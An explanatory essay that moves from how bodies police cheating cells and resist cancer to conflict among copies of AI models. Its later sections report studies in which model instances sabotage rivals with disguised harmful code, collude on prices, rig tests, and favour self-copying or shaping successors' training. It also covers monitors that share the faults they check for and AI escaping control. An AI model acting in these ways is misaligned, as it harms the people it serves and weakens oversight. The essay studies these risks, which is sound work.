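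Plants seem to manage without separating their germline early. The stem cells at a growing shoot tip produce leaves and wood for years before some of their descendants form flowers, so a mutation in a branch can reach its seeds. One explanation is that plant cells have rigid walls and cannot move, which confines a selfish lineage to the part of the plant where it arose (*Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline*). Branches also compete with one another, and those weakened by mutation usually end up in the shade and die (*Dwarfism in Pinus taeda originates from independent somatic mutations*).

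Plants also keep the cells that will form flowers from dividing often (*Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?*). They still pass on more mutations per generation than species that separate the germline early. *Do plants have a segregated germline?* argues that biologists know less than they usually assume about how late plants separate theirs.

Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024) compared 129 lineages of animals, plants, fungi and algae in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*. Lineages that separate the germline early had more cell types for their size. The pattern disappeared when the researchers left out animals, so some other feature of animals could explain it. Early separation may also have evolved for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as protecting the DNA in eggs and sperm from copying errors.

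### Body size as a test

In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet do not get vastly more cancer. This is known as Peto's paradox, because if every cell carried the same risk of cancer, large, long-lived animals should get far more of it than small, short-lived ones. Within a species, cancer does become more common with size, as it does in taller people and larger dogs.

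Nunney calculates the expected risk from a model in which a tumour starts when one cell has collected a full set of driver mutations:

expected cancers = C × (u × k × T)ᴹ

C is the number of stem cells, u the chance of a given driver mutation per division, k the number of divisions per year, T the number of years and M the number of driver mutations needed. Nunney applied this to colon cancer in the African elephant and the rock hyrax, a 3 kg relative that resembles the elephant's distant ancestors. He assumed that the hyrax has a 0.1% risk over its reproductive life and that the cancer requires four driver mutations. His results are as follows.

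| | Hyrax | Elephant with the hyrax's defences | Elephant that needs four more mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive life | 11 years | 65 years | 65 years |
| Colon stem cells | 10 million | 13 billion | 13 billion |
| Driver mutations needed | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Expected colon cancers per animal | 0.001 | About 1,700 | About 0.0002 |

An elephant with only a hyrax's defences against cancer would not live long enough to breed. Each extra mutation that a tumour needs cuts the elephant's risk about fifty-fold, so it needs only a few more safeguards. Disabling a tumour-suppressor gene usually takes two mutations, one for each copy, so two extra genes would require a tumour to acquire four more mutations.

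In *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (2023), Compton, Harris and colleagues analysed zoo records of 16,049 post-mortem examinations covering 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. The share of animals with any tumour, benign or malignant, rose by 2.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase in body mass. The share with malignant tumours rose by only about 0.7 points, and this increase was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for gestation length. At that rate, a four-tonne elephant would be less than four percentage points more likely than a 20-gram mouse to have a malignant tumour when it died.

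Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, used data on 263 species from the same project. They modelled the number of tumours in each species directly instead of converting the records to percentages. Malignant tumours were more common in larger species in all four groups. In birds and mammals, the slope against body mass was 0.126, which means that a species ten times as heavy has about a third more malignant tumours. In amphibians and in lizards and snakes, the slope against body length was 0.403.

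Butler and colleagues concluded that there is no paradox, because they took the paradox to mean that size makes no difference to cancer rates. Simons replied that the puzzle is why the difference is so small. In Butler and colleagues' results, the share of animals with malignant tumours rises from about 2.5% to 7% over a roughly 3,000-fold range of body mass. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Paradoxical indeed*. The two sides largely agree about enforcement, since Butler and colleagues also argue that birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth as they became larger.

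Their evidence that cancer defences improved as animals evolved larger bodies is less secure. Among birds and mammals of a given body size, species whose ancestors had changed size faster had less cancer. But as Compton and colleagues point out, the rate of change includes decreases in size as well as increases, so it does not directly test the claim.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Dujon and colleagues reanalysed several datasets and found that malignant tumours were somewhat more common in larger mammals, but deaths from cancer were slightly less common. To test how much the results depended on sampling, they reshuffled the number of examinations among species, and the trend in malignant tumours was significant in 42 of 50 trials. Captivity may also change cancer rates. These uncertainties are unlikely to hide a thousandfold increase in cancer, so larger animals must have a much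 lower risk per cell.

### Elephant genes and slower mutation

Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53* in each set of chromosomes, while humans have one. Sulak and colleagues (2016) found in *TP53 copy number expansion* that elephant cells kill themselves after unusually little DNA damage, and that the extra copies contribute to this response. Mouse cells given some of the elephant copies also became more sensitive to DNA damage (*How elephants beat cancer*).

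Elephants' 20 copies of TP53 may not have evolved to prevent cancer. Nunney found that the first extra copy was already broken before it multiplied. It could produce at most 157 of the protein's 390 amino acids, and 14 of the 19 extra copies now produce 88 or fewer. He found no convincing sign that selection favoured the extra copies, and their number fits random duplication. One or two may still be useful, which is all his model requires.

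Compton and colleagues reported that about 41% of Asian elephants had some kind of tumour, although estimates for malignant tumours range from 0.4% to 14.6%. A survey of 35 African elephants found no malignant tumours, but a sample that small could easily miss a rate of 5%. The earlier zoo study found no significant link across 15 species between how strongly cells respond to DNA damage and how common cancer is.

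In *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals*, Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2022) sequenced 208 colon crypts, the small pits in the colon's lining, from 56 animals of 16 species. Cells gained 47 single-letter DNA changes a year in humans and 796 in mice, and across the species the rate was almost exactly inversely proportional to lifespan. At these rates, a three-year-old mouse has about 2,400 changes per cell and an 80-year-old human about 3,800. Lifespan varied about 30-fold across the species and body mass about 40,000-fold, but the number of mutations at the end of life varied only about threefold.

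Slower mutation can therefore offset a longer life, but not a larger number of cells. If elephants follow the same pattern, slower mutation would cut the expected number of colon cancers per animal in Nunney's example from 1,700 to about 1.4. Other safeguards must account for the remaining reduction. The pattern may be weaker in other tissues, since human blood stem cells gather many more mutations by the end of life than those of mice (*The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*).

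### What the controls cost

An animal's cells are almost perfect clones, yet they face stronger enforcement than the members of most insect colonies. This fits Ågren and colleagues' argument that even clones need safeguards against new mutants. Comparisons between species suggest that the strength of enforcement depends on how many cells can mutate and for how long, as well as on how related they are.

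Enforcement is still incomplete. In the zoo records, the median species had malignant tumours in 3.2% of its animals, according to AACR's *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrate Species Decreases With Gestation Time*. Aktipis argues that bodies suppress cheating just strongly and long enough to reproduce. Selection only weakly favours stronger controls that mainly prevent cancer in old age, especially if they do harm earlier.

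Ageing is part of that harm. Senescent cells cannot form tumours, but they also cannot replace lost tissue, and they release substances that cause inflammation. Mice with a permanently overactive form of p53 get fewer tumours but age early, with thinning bones and shrinking organs. But stronger control need not cause early ageing. *The Role of TP53 in Adaptation and Evolution* reports that mice with extra copies of *TP53* resist cancer, and that one such strain, whose extra copies were under normal control, aged normally. The harm may therefore come more from p53 acting when there is no damage than from a strong response to damage.

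Killing damaged cells also destroys tissue that might have recovered. During chemotherapy, for example, p53 kills many healthy blood-forming cells. The body must then replace them through further cell divisions, each of which can introduce new mutations.

T cells can also attack healthy cells and cause autoimmune disease, so the body destroys many of the T cells that react to its own proteins and restrains others with the same inhibitory signals that tumours exploit. Drugs that block these signals can make T cells destroy a tumour, but in some patients the T cells also attack the gut, skin or thyroid.

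## Whether exact copying spares AI systems the cheating that mutation causes

A body needs controls on its cells partly because cells make mistakes when they copy their DNA, whereas computers can copy an AI model exactly. A language model, such as the ones behind chatbots, consists mainly of its weights, the millions to trillions of numbers that training adjusts to determine how the model responds to text. An operator who needs more capacity copies the file of weights to more machines. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own task and its own context, which is the text it is working from. If mutation were the only source of conflict within clones, instances of one model would not conflict.

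### Copying without errors

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate of at most one per ten billion letters of DNA copied, after proofreading and repair. A human cell copies about six billion letters before it divides, so this rate allows up to 0.6 new mutations per division, close to the estimate of one per division for human colon stem cells.

A small language model with 600 million weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 9.6 billion bits. If computers copied bits only as accurately as cells copy DNA, each copy of that model would contain about one error, and each copy of a model with a trillion weights would contain about 1,600. Computers can catch such errors by comparing a hash of the copy with a hash of the original. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and in practice it changes if even one bit of the file does. With a 256-bit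 hash, a randomly damaged file has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of passing, and the operator can repeat any copy that fails.

Errors also need not build up when a model is copied repeatedly. A cell's DNA is a copy of a copy, so after 50 divisions it contains the uncorrected mistakes of all 50. An operator can make the fiftieth copy of a model from the original file. Cosmic rays or faulty chips can still alter the weights of a running instance, but the damage disappears when the instance stops, unless someone saves the altered weights.

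*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) concludes that a model cannot evolve if it reproduces by copying its own weights file, because its copies do not vary. Hintze's experiments suggest that selection can favour exact copying. Each population had 100 tiny language models, which reproduced by writing a program that copied their weights with small random changes. At the highest mutation rate, harmful changes accumulated and most populations died out. In twelve others, the models came to write the program with two stray characters that made the computer ignore the instruction to change the weights. Every copy was exact from then on. Such models spread because none of their offspring are defective mutants.

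Organisms cannot copy their genes that accurately. Selection also lowers their mutation rates, but only until further accuracy takes too much time or energy, or brings too small a benefit for selection to act on.

### What still makes instances differ

Instances with identical weights can behave very differently, and some of these differences carry over to later copies. In the table, "system prompt" means standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text, and "fine-tuning" means further training that adjusts the weights of a finished model.

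| What differs | Does it reach later copies? |
|---|---|
| Chance, since models usually pick each word partly at random | Only if later instances read the output |
| Context | Not by default, because it ends with the instance |
| Saved notes or memory files | Yes, in instances that load them |
| Assigned task | Usually not, because each instance gets its own |
| Edited system prompt or tools | Yes, in instances that start from the edited version |
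| Fine-tuning | Yes, exactly, in every copy of the new weights |
| Training a successor on a model's outputs | Partly |

Differences between AI instances that disappear when an instance ends are like the effect of diet on amoebae of a single strain, which selection could not act on. Saved notes, prompts and fine-tuned weights are more like genes, because changes to them can persist through many generations of instances.

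Training a successor on a model's outputs is much less exact. Hintze had a model with 600 million weights generate text, then trained a new network of the same design to match its predictions. After training on two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the new model scored above chance on standard tests by only about a third as much as the original. It retained more of the facts that the original predicted most confidently. Hintze studied only one generation but expects more to be lost with each further generation.

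Inexact reproduction can also produce variants that spread and then ruin their population. In another of Hintze's experiments, each model wrote out a program that trained its offspring, and mistakes in the writing acted as mutations. He selected parents by how quickly they reproduced. One mutant program reproduced very quickly because it barely trained its model, and in generation 17 it supplied 99 of the 100 parents. Its offspring could not reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation.

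The mutant exploited nothing that the others had produced, so it was not a cheat by Leeks and colleagues' definition. But it spread by skipping work that its own lineage needed. When Hintze instead gave every model the same computing budget and made success depend on offspring that could themselves reproduce, the share of exact copies among offspring rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations.

### When later copies inherit acquired changes

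Copying a fine-tuned model also copies the changes that fine-tuning made to its weights, whereas animals do not genetically pass on what they learn. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how much faster this makes adaptation. Each individual chooses one of two actions, and in each generation only one action succeeds, the same one for everybody. Suppose the first action succeeds in 90% of generations. The lineage whose members choose it 90% of the time grows fastest in the long run, because the 10% who choose the other action survive when the first fails. This lineage outgrows one that splits evenly between the actions by an average factor of about 1.44 per generation. If it begins as one individual in a million, it reaches half of the population by natural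 selection in about 38 generations. Selection alone cannot produce the best behaviour if no individual already has it.

Now suppose that individuals in each generation learn, close half of the remaining gap and pass on the result. A lineage that starts at 50% reaches about 89% in five generations, even if no individual had the best behaviour at the start. Lo and Zhao find that adaptation is faster if individuals also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best, as long as learning is effective enough. But if the test that picks the best variant is flawed, generating more variants only speeds up convergence on the wrong behaviour.

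Acquired changes can also be less random than mutations. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that AI systems could improve by design rather than by chance. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics by taking up genes from other lineages. A language model could similarly identify a function it lacks and find code that provides it.

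Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems change in this way but conclude that this makes AI development less like Darwinian evolution, though not slower. When developers copy improvements from one another and redesign whole systems at once, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection has less influence on what comes next.

Learning could produce many cheaters at once, rather than one at a time as mutation does. If a thousand instances each learn from their own results, and taking credit for others' work improves those results, all thousand may learn to do it. A developer can reduce this risk by fine-tuning the original file and replacing every copy, because no unchanged instances remain for the changed ones to exploit. The risk is greater when users fine-tune their copies separately and then run them together.

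### Identical weights with opposed goals

The kind of cheating that arises in clones requires heritable differences that affect reproduction. Instances of a model can come into conflict without such differences. Suppose a company and its supplier both use the same model to negotiate a price. Both instances have the same weights and follow the same rule, which is to get the best deal for whoever instructs them. But because they take instructions from different parties, any money one instance gains for its side comes from the other side.

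Selection usually prevents such conflict between clone-mates because they carry the same genes. Training does not factor in a model instance's effects on other instances unless the developer builds that in. Suppose an instance can save itself one hour of work by causing another instance five hours. Under Hamilton's rule with r = 1, selection would act against this, because the five hours lost exceed the one hour saved. Training would favour it if each instance were scored only on its own time, and discourage it if both were scored on their total time. The importance that training gives to other instances' results therefore corresponds to relatedness among cells, and identical weights do not determine it.

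Models also don't usually treat an exact copy as themselves. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, told five models that another deployment existed with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked whether it was them. They also asked whether the models would approve of being shut down if their work went to an identical deployment, or if it went to an unrelated one. They repeated the questions after fine-tuning each model on 1,200 short dialogues that discussed what "I" refers to but expressed no preferences or intentions. The table gives averages across the five models.

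| What the dialogues identified as "I" | Said the copy "is me" | Approved an identical replacement | Approved an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| The weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| The goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| The preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| The model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| The single running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Without the extra training, the models did not favour an identical replacement and, if anything, approved the unrelated one more often. A modest amount of training could produce strong favouritism or make the models reject nearly every replacement. So how a model treats its copies depends heavily on training, even though the copies are identical in every case.

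These were answers to hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and Hao and Ho did not test whether the models would act on them. The two deployments also had the same goal. A model that calls a copy with the same goal "me" might still work against one with an opposing task.

Training a model to identify with its copies had side effects too. Models that identified with their weights approved of making an extra copy of themselves that served no purpose in 53% of responses, up from 15% before the training. In another scenario, where models could choose what to emphasize in a successor's training data, they increased the share of examples that taught their own idea of "I" in 67 to 88% of responses, depending on which idea they had learned. If models really did this, an acquired trait could spread to later models because it promotes its own transmission, without anyone selecting it.

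### Breeding or natural selection?

Inherited differences cause cheating to evolve only if selection acts on them, and researchers disagree about how close AI systems are to such selection. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI", systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, they distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which systems succeed and control their reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple digital organisms.

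They also doubt that breeding will stay safe. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help the systems escape, unlike traits such as milk or wool that farmers have bred for in animals. Unless control is perfect, it also favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Boudry and Friederich had argued earlier that AI development resembles domestication. Developers, customers and regulators mostly want obedient and helpful systems, they said, so competition between companies need not produce selfish ones. Boudry replies to the new warning in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where he considers the objection that thousands of users now copy and modify models whose weights anyone can download. He answers that these users are still breeders, even though they are many and have different tastes, as were the people who bred medieval crops and dogs. Some of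 them may want harmful systems, but he argues that the harm then comes from human intentions, not blind selection. He adds that chess programs now play far better than humans without having become harder to control.

Boudry also examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code and keeps promising versions. Müller and his co-authors had presented it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry counts it as breeding because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions reproduce. He does accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous, and he thinks some will probably do so eventually.

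In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer a shorter version of Boudry's argument. They point out that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by breaking into other computers. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged animals by appearance and behaviour, without understanding their genes. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

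Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the reports of self-copying do not show that evolution has begun. Hintze argues that a system that copies only its weights produces no variation for selection to act on. It could evolve if it also passed on edited prompts or notes.

Boudry's comparison with domestication is less reassuring about cheating than about dominance, because human control over a group does not guarantee control over competition inside it. Beekeepers control their hives but not which workers lay eggs, and the parasitic Cape lineage spread anyway. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it.

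### A market in which only the prompts evolve

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested whether instances with identical weights can evolve through their system prompts. Each simulated market contained 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 25 rounds, the agents did a calculation with five-digit numbers. They started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

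In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one. The model wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting that of one of the five most profitable agents, with instructions to vary the prompt but not to improve it. The agents received no feedback and did not know the payment rules, so they could not plan around them.

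The researchers also ran a control without selection. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Average number of the 20 founding lineages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
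| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

An agent that used 309 tokens per answer in the second market lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents with prompts that led to shorter answers lasted longer and left more copies. But shorter answers were more often wrong, because working through the calculation takes tokens, so accuracy collapsed even though nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers.

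The control helps to separate the effects of selection from those of rewriting. Accuracy also rose in the control, and although the rise was not statistically significant, the model may tend to write prompts that encourage more careful work. Rewriting could therefore explain part of the improvement in the first market, where final accuracy was still significantly higher than in the control. It cannot explain why accuracy collapsed in the second market, because accuracy in the control moved in the opposite direction.

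The experiment shows that exact copies of a model can evolve if their prompts vary and successful prompts spread. By Boudry's standard this was breeding, because people set the rules, yet it still damaged a trait that the rules did not cover. The agents were not cheating, because they never worked together and had no shared benefit to exploit. The researchers also designed the experiment to replace bankrupt agents with altered copies of successful ones, which real markets may do less reliably.

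### Lineages that fail together

Whole lineages of AI systems can also compete with each other. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model one danger of exact copying, that instances with the same weights and infrastructure can all fail at once. In the model, some instances devote part of their resources to serving people, while others use everything to make more copies. After a failure, people help restore the instances.

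If people mainly restore instances that have served them, selection can favour lineages that provide some service, even though providing it slows their growth in normal times. When people also reward service directly, selection favours full cooperation under a condition that resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's choices in place of relatedness. The advantage disappears if people cannot tell which instances served them, or if a lineage becomes good enough at restoring itself. General benefits, such as a larger human population that can support more AI, are not enough to sustain service, because lineages that contribute nothing receive them too.

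## Conflict among copies of one AI model and the case for enforcement

Instances of one model can have opposed goals because different people instruct them. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes what happened when such instances met.

In each episode, the researchers put three instances of the same model on separate machines and told each one to translate the same Python program, on a fourth machine, into another programming language. Each instance had a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The program could end up in only one language, so the instructions conflicted. Episodes lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 with each model.

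Instances of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' processes, and planted harmful code disguised as another instance's work. Some episodes ended by force, when one instance locked the others out, and some ended when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, often after the instances removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to step in. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were never resolved.

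The three instances in each episode had the same weights but different goals, so the goals explain why they fought. Every model faced the same clash, but some reached truces far more often than others, so the weights affected how the fights ended. The experiment can't show whether identical weights made the conflict milder or worse, because it did not compare these groups with groups that mixed different models. The conflict was not cheating in the biological sense, because the instances had no shared benefit to exploit.

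Instances that reached a truce did not always show restraint or do their jobs well. In some Mythos episodes, one instance locked the others out before relenting. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the instances held a contest over whose version of the program performed best. In one of these, the instance translating the program into Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but favoured Rust. The losers gave way, which ended the conflict but meant abandoning their own instructions.

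### When behaving alike does the harm

Copies can also do badly because they make the same choices. When Anthropic's instances played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their scores.

In a typical version of the game, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player that cooperates therefore gives up 1 point and adds 2 to its partner's score, so Hamilton's rule favours cooperation at r = 1. Cooperating is also better for a selfish player that is certain its partner will make the same choice, since it then gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Anthropic's instances were similar enough to defect together but did not use that similarity to cooperate.

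In another experiment, instances had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, sending up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. People might also overload such a system, but Anthropic expects them to vary more in how they respond.

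Sometimes acting alike benefited the instances and harmed outsiders, much as parasitic Cape honeybees harm their hosts. Anthropic had between three and eight instances sell the same goods, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched prices to the penny by reading a public list.

AI agents with different weights can also collude. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents run competing firms. Pairs running the same model colluded no more than pairs running different models.

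### Failures that reach many copies at once

Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that copies of an AI model can go wrong together. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the paper in August 2026, after several cases of agents coordinating without permission. Misbehaviour can spread from one instance to another, for example when an instance sees its peers breaking a rule and takes this as a reason to join them. Many instances may also encounter the same trigger, such as a file in a shared code repository, and react to it in the same way.

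Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of a model, each with a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If they misbehave independently, about ten do so each day and the company soon notices. If they always misbehave together, all 1,000 do so on one day in 100 and none do on the other days. The average is the same, but a short test would probably miss the problem when they misbehave together.

The evidence that misbehaviour spreads is still limited. Anderson acknowledges that agents probably found their peers' messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have given them an excuse rather than changed their behaviour. He also cites a study that found this kind of spread easy to prevent at present. Instances could also misbehave together because of a shared trigger, without influencing each other. Anthropic's experiments show how often instances in the same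 situation make the same choice. For example, 18 of 30 instances that started work at the same time gave their branch of a project the same name. This choice was harmless, so it doesn't show how often serious failures would coincide.

### Groups of hundreds of agents

Different instructions can turn copies of one model into cooperators and free riders. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for games that set individual gain against the good of the group. In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it, and all contributions are doubled and shared equally among the players. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote strategies that contributed 68% of the time on average when told to favour the group, and 8% when told to be selfish.

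The researchers then simulated 512 users. Each user chose a model and one of the two attitudes, and tended to copy users whose agents earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

| Game | Group-minded agents, groups of 4 | Group-minded agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
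|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster if at least half contribute | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

A player gains more by free riding in a large group. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of its unit in a group of four but only a thirty-second of it in a group of 64. Large groups formed at random also differ less from one another, which weakens selection between groups. Willis and colleagues think this selection probably explains why cooperation survived better in groups of four. It is probably not the whole explanation, because an agent that always contributed would still lose half a unit on its contribution each round in a group of that size. The strategies could also respond to how many players had contributed in the previous round, which let cooperators stop helping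 free riders.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the rules could restore cooperation among six models, each told to maximize its own points. The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The next table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, first in an equal mixture of the models and then after simulated selection favoured the models that earned the most points.

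| Rules | Equal mixture | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One game, no extra rules | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners, with a record of past behaviour | 23–32% | Not tested |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on each agent's actions | 80% | 100% |

Selection reduced cooperation when defecting was advantageous and increased it when the rules favored cooperating. Like fair meiosis, mediators and contracts remove the gain from cheating instead of punishing it afterwards. But someone must be able to enforce a contract, and agents must be able to agree on one, whereas Anthropic's three instances did not know about one another at first.

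### Do sanctions work on AI agents?

Agents that can punish free riders do not necessarily do so. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, put seven agents in a public goods game with two groups to choose from. In one group, members could spend a token either to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one token. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people in an earlier experiment with a similar design did the opposite.

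Agents running Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens and hardly ever punished anyone. Agents running o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 and usually chose the group without sanctions, so sanctions did little to restrain the worst free riders. These models are now old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

Penalties also have to be large enough. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, a 2025 study of punishment strategies, defectors took over by the second round when the language model set the severity of the penalties. When the researchers set heavier penalties, the agents switched to cooperating. Punishment may also fail with agents that do not adjust to what happens in a game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that small models kept their contributions steady or raised them over ten rounds,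 whereas people's contributions fell.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the most direct test of outside enforcement. Their agents managed two firms that each sold two products, and they could collude by taking one product each. The researchers did 90 runs under each of three conditions. The first had no rules against collusion, and in the second the agents' instructions prohibited it. In the third, a program monitored the market and could warn a firm, fine it 35 to 100% of its profit for the round, or suspend it.

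Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 6% with sanctions. The difference between having no rules and having the ban was too small and inconsistent to show that the ban worked. Sanctions clearly changed behaviour, but the program still had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, so the threat of punishment was not enough by itself.

The researchers measured collusion by how far the firms had divided up the market, which the program also monitored, so the agents may partly have learned to avoid what the program could detect. Profits fell by 16%, which suggests that competition increased, but some of that fall came from the fines.

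### Resetting copies to a trusted state

Some groups of copies might need little enforcement among themselves. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, which are hypothetical software models of individual human brains. An operator could test an emulation's loyalties thoroughly, save it in that state and run as many copies as needed. The operator would delete each copy after a short period of work and start a fresh one, so that experience had little time to change any copy's values.

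Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of copies that accept such deletion for the sake of shared aims. He expects these groups to cooperate without laws and to outcompete emulations that want to preserve themselves. In Frank's model, close relatives similarly have little need for policing because there is little selfishness to suppress. However, Shulman proposes enforcement between groups with different aims. Teams with members from each group would look for treaty violations, and operators would regularly reset these teams too.

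A reset resembles a single-cell bottleneck, because both remove the differences that have built up within a group. A reset also lets the operator choose and test the starting state. After a bottleneck, though, a group founded by an obligate cheater fails, and groups with healthy founders replace it. If every AI copy starts from the same saved state, they all share any flaw that the tests missed, and there is no healthy group to replace them.

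Resetting also cannot remove a conflict that comes from the instructions. Anthropic's instances turned on one another within four hours, without years of separate experience. A reset does not erase what instances have left elsewhere, such as notes, code or messages. Anderson describes a company that cleared a hidden message board without noticing what it was, and whose agents eventually set it up again.

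Shulman's argument also requires copies to accept being replaced. Hao and Ho's results suggest that whether language models would accept this depends on their training.

### Controlling who can make copies

Another approach is to control copying itself. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's main recommendation is that people keep complete, central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Developers could do this for model weights by making every copy from a protected original.

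Early separation of the germline is the biological counterpart of control over copying, and it does not stop tumours. Control over copying would also not have stopped Anthropic's instances from sabotaging one another, because they did so without copying their weights.

When the germline is separate, natural selection favours body cells that help the body, but preventing an AI instance from copying itself gives it no similar incentive to help other instances. It will help them only if its training or instructions lead it to.

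AI systems also have ways around the barrier. Instances can pass information through shared files, and developers may train new models on text that earlier models wrote or that describes their behaviour. Anderson thinks that accounts of a recent incident will almost certainly end up in training data, though he does not expect them to have a large effect. Controlling copying therefore helps prevent selfish lineages from evolving, but it is not enough to prevent conflict between instances that are already running.

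### Monitors that share the fault they look for

Copies are likely to need enforcement for as long as they run if they have conflicting instructions or can keep and share what they learn. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents can conflict even if each faithfully serves its own user, because the users' interests may differ. The case for enforcement is weaker for short-lived copies with the same goal, but a rare failure could still justify monitoring if it affected all of them at once.

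Monitoring resembles the policing of workers' eggs in insect colonies, but workers can probably use chemical cues on the eggs, while a harmful action by an AI instance may carry no such mark. Honeybee workers also differ genetically, whereas if a company uses a second instance of the same model as a monitor, the monitor has the same weights as the instance it inspects.

Suppose a model misses a certain kind of dangerous code 10% of the time. If a second model's mistakes are equally common but independent, only 1% of the dangerous code gets past both. If the second model is a copy that makes exactly the same mistakes, 10% still gets through, however many copies check it.

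A monitor may also be too lenient towards its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge actions either in a new conversation or in the one where the actions had taken place. Models were often more lenient in the original conversation, especially about actions they had just taken themselves. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious hidden instruction. Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect.

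Starting the monitor in a new conversation therefore removes much of this bias, even if the monitor has the same weights, but it does not remove gaps in what the model knows or can recognize. Anderson recommends using a different model, preferably from another family. This should help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same basic design.

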